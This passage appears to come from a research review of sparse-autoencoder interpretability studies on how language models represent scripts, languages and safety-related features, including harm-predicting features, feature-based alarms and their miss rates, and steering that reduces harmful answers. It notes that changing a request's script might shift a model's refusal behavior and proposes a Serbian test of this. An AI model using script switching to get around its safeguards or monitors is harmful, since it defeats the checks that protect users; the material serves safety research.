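Tokenization is another possible cause. The Cyrillic sentences averaged 2.26 tokens per word, compared with 1.98 for the Latin ones. Karne found that sentences with a larger difference in token count shared slightly fewer features between scripts. The correlation was −0.17, so differences in token count accounted for about 3% of the variation in overlap.

Karne concludes that tokenization does not drive the script effect, but the test supports a narrower claim. The test used overlap averaged over all layers, while the difference in miss rates is concentrated in later layers. It also considered only the number of tokens, but nearly every word has different tokens in the two scripts even when the counts are equal, and the model may have learned the Latin tokens better.

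Karne reads the features only at the last token, which is a more serious limitation for anyone building an alarm. The published examples end in a full stop, so the test often measures whether a feature for "diseases" is still active after the sentence is over. A feature could respond to the Serbian word for disease and be inactive by the end. An alarm that checked every token would catch that case, so its miss rate could be much lower than 35%. Karne chose the last token because it separated related from unrelated sentences better than averaging over the whole text or taking each feature's maximum.

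### Romanized text

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the overlap of 0.73. The study converted sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Japanese to Latin letters and compared the neurons and SAE features associated with each language before and after. The Jaccard overlap was usually below 0.3, and romanized text shared almost no neurons or features with English either. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect, leaving an overlap of about 0.6.

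Karne counted every feature active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues selected only those active mainly in one or a few languages. Their SAE features also had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature that common can hardly represent a topic such as disease. It more likely reflects the script or very frequent words, which would explain why it changes with the alphabet.

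Romanized text is also less natural than Serbian in either script. Verma and colleagues produced it with a program, whose spellings may differ from those of people who type Hindi in Latin letters. They argue that the models still understood it, because the models' English translations were close to human ones. But romanization lowered Llama 3 8B's translation score from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese, compared with a drop from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian. A failure to understand the text therefore probably doesn't explain the low overlap for Russian, though it might for Japanese.

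The script-bound neurons affect what a model writes. Verma and colleagues took the neurons they had found only with Hindi in its native script and replaced their activations with averages from English text. In Llama 3 8B, this raised perplexity on Hindi to 7.7 times its normal level. Doing the same with neurons found in both scripts raised it by only 6%. These results are consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym circuit, which has separate features for concepts and for language.

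Verma and colleagues suggest that changing the script of a request could change a model's safety behavior by sending the text through different internal components, even if the meaning stays the same. They didn't test this, and Karne's sentences contained no harmful requests. Karne describes a "deception" feature that weakens outside English, but only as a hypothetical example. A safety feature might be more robust than one for political leaders if developers trained the model to refuse in many languages, or less robust if they trained it mainly in English.

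Serbian would be a good language for this test because the same text can be written in Cyrillic or Latin script. Researchers could write harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones in Cyrillic, convert them to Latin, and record the refusals and the activity of the relevant features at every token. A difference in refusal rates between the scripts could not come from bad translation or cultural differences, which have complicated nearly every other comparison of refusals between languages.

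## Safety features and language identity in eight languages

The Serbian test covered features for ordinary topics, such as political leaders. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared features that predict whether a model will give a harmful answer with features that identify the language of the prompt. If the two kinds are hard to separate, a developer who changes a feature to make a model safer may also change the language it answers in.

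The study covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. The languages span five families and five scripts, but none is as low-resource as Yoruba.

### Scoring features by what they predict

The prompts came from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 English questions about harmful or ethically doubtful uses of technology. Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated them with Google Translate and had each model answer them. Three other language models then voted on whether each answer was harmful. The features came from the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

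To score a feature, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(f; y) = \sum_{f,\,y} p(f, y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f, y)}{p(f)\,p(y)}$$

Here $f$ is the feature's activity and $y$ is whether the answer was harmful. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 Hindi prompts and harmless answers to another 50. A feature that is active before 40 of the harmful answers and 10 of the harmless ones has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. If it is active before 25 of each, it tells us nothing and scores 0. A feature with the reverse pattern (10 and 40) also gets 0.28, so Upadhyaya and Sikdar added a sign, positive if the feature is more active before harmful answers and negative if it is more active before harmless ones. (They used the strength of the activation, not just whether the feature was on.)

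At each layer, the five features with the highest scores were the "harm features" for Hindi, and the five with the lowest were the "harmless features". The language features came from pooling the prompts from all eight languages and replacing the label with "Hindi or not".

The name "harm feature" is easy to misread. Every prompt in the set is potentially harmful, so a feature that predicts a harmful answer may indicate that the model is about to comply, or that it has missed the harm. The harm direction in Sarvam-30B, by contrast, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar often describe their harm features as "harm detection", but their labels don't support that description.

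### Different features, same direction

Upadhyaya and Sikdar call two sets of features entangled if they overlap or point in similar directions. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index. For direction, they used the vector $v_i$ that each feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. For each feature in set $A$, they found the most similar vector in set $B$ and averaged the results:

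$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in B} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose the main harm feature is number 12 in Russian, with the vector (3, 4), and number 87 in Arabic, with the vector (4, 3). The overlap is 0 because the feature numbers differ, but the cosine between the vectors is 0.96, so both features push the later layers in nearly the same direction. An alarm that monitors only feature 12 would still miss harmful requests in Arabic.

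English and Hindi, by contrast, have almost no harm features in common at layer 25 of Llama. Their overlap is 0 and their similarity is 0.021, close to the score of about 0.018 that random vectors in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would get. Random vectors score above 0 because the measure always picks the best of five matches.

The two measures are not independent, because a feature in both sets has a cosine of 1 with itself and adds 0.2 to the average. In the late layers of Qwen, the harm features for Arabic and Russian have an overlap of 0.515 and a similarity of 0.684. At that overlap, the languages share about 3.4 of their five features, which accounts for nearly all of the similarity. Hindi in Qwen is a better example of different features with similar directions. Its harm and language features have a late-layer overlap of only 0.090 but a similarity of 0.570, and shared features can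 explain at most 0.17 of that similarity.

### Late safety signals and an isolated English

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and harmless signals that peak in the last third of the layers | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Similarity of harm and language features, late layers | 0.30 (average) | 0.34 (average) | 0.08–0.13 |
| Where languages share the most safety features | middle | late | middle |
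| Highest late-layer similarity between any two languages | 0.275 | 0.752 | 0.481 |
| Highest late-layer similarity between English and another language | 0.091 | 0.248 | 0.101 |

Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that languages share the most in the middle layers, while safety signals are strongest in the late ones. This holds for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen both peak in the late layers. In Llama and Gemma, a developer who wants a change to carry over to other languages might therefore have to make it in the middle layers, where it has less effect on safety.

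We should expect some entanglement between safety features and language identity in late layers. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, most of them in the middle to late layers. Activating such features could switch the language of the output. Safety features that are strongest at the same depth may well affect word choice too.

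The contrast between Gemma and the other two models may partly reflect dictionary size. Gemma's dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer, Llama's 32,768 and Qwen's 114,688, and late-layer entanglement rises in the same order. A larger dictionary can divide one concept among several similar features, which makes a close match between two sets more likely. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's dictionaries are equally large at every depth, yet in the early layers its similarity between harm and language features (0.09–0.22) was not far below that of Llama and Qwen.

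English was the most isolated language in all three models, which seems to conflict with the success of the English refusal direction elsewhere. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest that safety transfer from English may lack a geometric basis. However, they didn't test transfer from English, and the five features that best predict harmful answers don't necessarily add up to the direction that produces refusals.

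English also differs from the other seven languages in ways unrelated to safety. The English prompts are originals, and the rest are machine translations. Models also give fewer harmful answers in English, which leaves fewer examples for finding harm features. A dictionary trained mostly on English may have many precise features for English and only a few broad ones for the other languages, which would make those languages look alike. In Qwen, the languages that shared the most were Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. They belong to five families and use four scripts, so neither grammar nor script is a likely explanation.

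### Answers that switch language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar then changed safety features while the models wrote the first 100 tokens of their answers. The similarity column shows how close the changed features were to the language features at that layer.

| Model and language | Change | Similarity to language features | Harmful answers | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hindi | Harm features removed | 0.518 | 27.2% → 8.2% | 76.1% |
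| Qwen, Hindi | Harm features removed | 0.541 | 50.9% → 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, Hindi | Harm features removed | 0.041 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama, German | Harmless features strengthened | 0.093 | 28.3% → 16.2% | 92% |

The share of lines written in Hindi fell substantially in Llama and Qwen but hardly changed in Gemma. In German, the share of lines in the right language fell by about 6 percentage points.

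The largest language switch came from a test that removed the Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points, and the model answered one Vietnamese request with a refusal in Chinese. The share fell by 5 points in Gemma and by less than half a point in Llama. Layer 19 is about 70% of the way through Qwen but less than halfway through Gemma, so depth may explain part of the difference.

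A control makes the role of the language features more convincing. Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the Qwen test with safety features that were almost perpendicular to the language features. The answers stayed in Vietnamese. Harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, rather than to 15.6% as in the original test, so separating safety from language reduced the safety gain.

Harmful answers became less common in this test, which is odd because removing features that predict harmless answers should, if anything, make a model less safe. The decline suggests that how well a feature predicts an answer is a poor guide to what happens when someone changes the feature.

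The grading also favors interventions that damage a model. The judges were instructed to count incoherent answers as safe, so some of the improvement in Hindi may consist of garbled text. *AfriGuard* (2026), which concerns refusals in African languages, instead gives a low safety rating to answers that avoid harm only by being incoherent. The German result is more trustworthy because none of the answers fell into the two lowest fluency classes. Human reviewers agreed with the judges on about 94% of a sample of answers, but agreement doesn't help if the rule is too generous. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also report no results on harmless requests, so the interventions may have caused false refusals.

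They tested the same harm features in Llama on MultiJail, a second set of harmful prompts:

| Language | Similarity to language features | Harmful answers | Relative reduction | Loss of the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 12.2% → 5.1% | 58% | 4 points |
| Arabic | 0.325 | 20.9% → 13.6% | 35% | 11 points |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 28.5% → 21.7% | 24% | 23 points |
| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 26.5% → 19.6% | 26% | 20 points |

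Upadhyaya and Sikdar emphasize that the rate of harmful answers fell by about 7 percentage points in every language. That drop eliminated more than half of the harmful answers in English but only about a quarter in Chinese and Vietnamese. Entanglement predicted the side effects fairly well, although Chinese and Vietnamese are in the wrong order. Llama's starting rate for Vietnamese is 26.45% on both benchmarks, an unlikely coincidence that may be due to an error in one of the tables.

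### The model or the dictionary?

All of these results depend on the dictionaries. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained the ones for Llama and Qwen on a mix that was 64% text from the Pile, which is mostly English, and 35% chatbot conversations. For Gemma, they used a dictionary from Google's Gemma Scope, a collection that Andrylie and colleagues describe as trained mainly on English. The quality checks for Llama and Qwen used English Wikipedia text and samples from the training mix, so they don't show how accurately these dictionaries represent Hindi. If a feature seems to be missing in Hindi, the model may lack it, or the dictionary may have failed to capture it.

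Comparing only the top five features adds to the problem, because two languages could rely on the same ten features but rank them so differently that their top fives don't overlap. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compared the 100 features most associated with informal language in each of three languages. Nine features were on all three lists at one layer and ten at another, but a comparison of only the top five could have missed most of them.

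*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) directly tested the effect of the training language. It compared dictionaries trained on English Wikipedia with otherwise identical ones trained on Wikipedia in 21 languages, using each to steer translations into a chosen language. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the English dictionary put 61% of the outputs into the intended language and the multilingual one 57%, although translation quality was slightly higher with the multilingual one. At layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual dictionary was slightly better on both measures. The paper concludes that multilingual training consistently helps, but these differences are too small to support that conclusion.

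Llama-Scope, a widely used public dictionary for Llama, failed almost completely at the same layer, with 0.1% of outputs in the intended language. The fault was in the dictionary, but anyone who had tried only Llama-Scope might have concluded that Llama has no usable language signal at that layer. English training data alone can't explain the failure, because the other dictionary trained on English worked.

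This doesn't rule out English dictionaries as a cause of the safety results. Steering adds a combination of many features, so the dictionary only has to get their sum roughly right. An auditor looking for one feature that represents harm in Hindi needs a much better dictionary. The training runs may also have been too short to reveal a difference. The paper gives their size as 2.1 billion tokens, but the listed settings amount to only about 123 million.

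Qian and Scherrer measured how accurately three public sets of dictionaries reconstruct the activation at the last token. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the scores were 0.90–0.96 for Gemma 3, 0.45–0.73 for Qwen3.5 and 0.26–0.55 for Llama 3.1. Failing to find a feature is therefore much weaker evidence of its absence in Llama than in Gemma. Even when a dictionary is accurate, its features may not control the output. In Gemma's later layers, 50 features captured over 90% of the difference between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, yet changing features from this group did not switch the output from one language to the other.

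### Can languages exchange their features?

A feature may be active in two languages but predict opposite behavior in each. In an informal experiment with Gemma 2 2B, one feature predicted refusals in English but was associated with non-refusals in Japanese. Many other features that predicted refusals in English lost this connection in Japanese, Dutch or Spanish. The evidence is weak, because a search through thousands of features will find some that match English refusals by chance, and these would fail in other languages. The grader also read only the first 30 tokens of each answer, which may be too few to identify a polite refusal in Japanese.

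Changing a feature is a better test than correlating it with answers. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model begin translating. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, 22 features recurred across four combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. Only one of the 22 in each model consistently improved translations when doubled and worsened them when removed.

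In Gemma 2, doubling that one feature improved translation in all 23 combinations of languages and instructions, including some without any English. The feature came from a Gemma Scope dictionary, which was trained mainly on English, so such a dictionary can contain a feature that has the same effect in many languages. But if safety features behave similarly, most of those that recur across languages may have little influence on refusals.

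In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether feature values can be swapped between languages. They used school math problems that a model had solved correctly in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For two solutions to the same problem in different languages, they found the features active in both, copied their values from one solution into the other, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If a feature has the same function in both languages, copying its value should change these probabilities very little.

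They also trained a second set of dictionaries to give similar features to the same problem in every language. These dictionaries made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer, but the shared features were often no easier to exchange:

| Model | Active features shared between languages, ordinary dictionary | Layers where exchanging features became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 11–62% | 25 of 25 |
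| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

Gemma provides the clearest evidence against relying on overlap. Its languages shared about 90% of their active features, yet exchanging those features' values changed the model's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Part of this disruption comes from exchanging more than 100 features at once. But at the Gemma layer where Bogdanov and Huang ran a control, values from a different math problem disrupted the output no more than values from the same problem. Many of the shared features are therefore probably active on any math problem.
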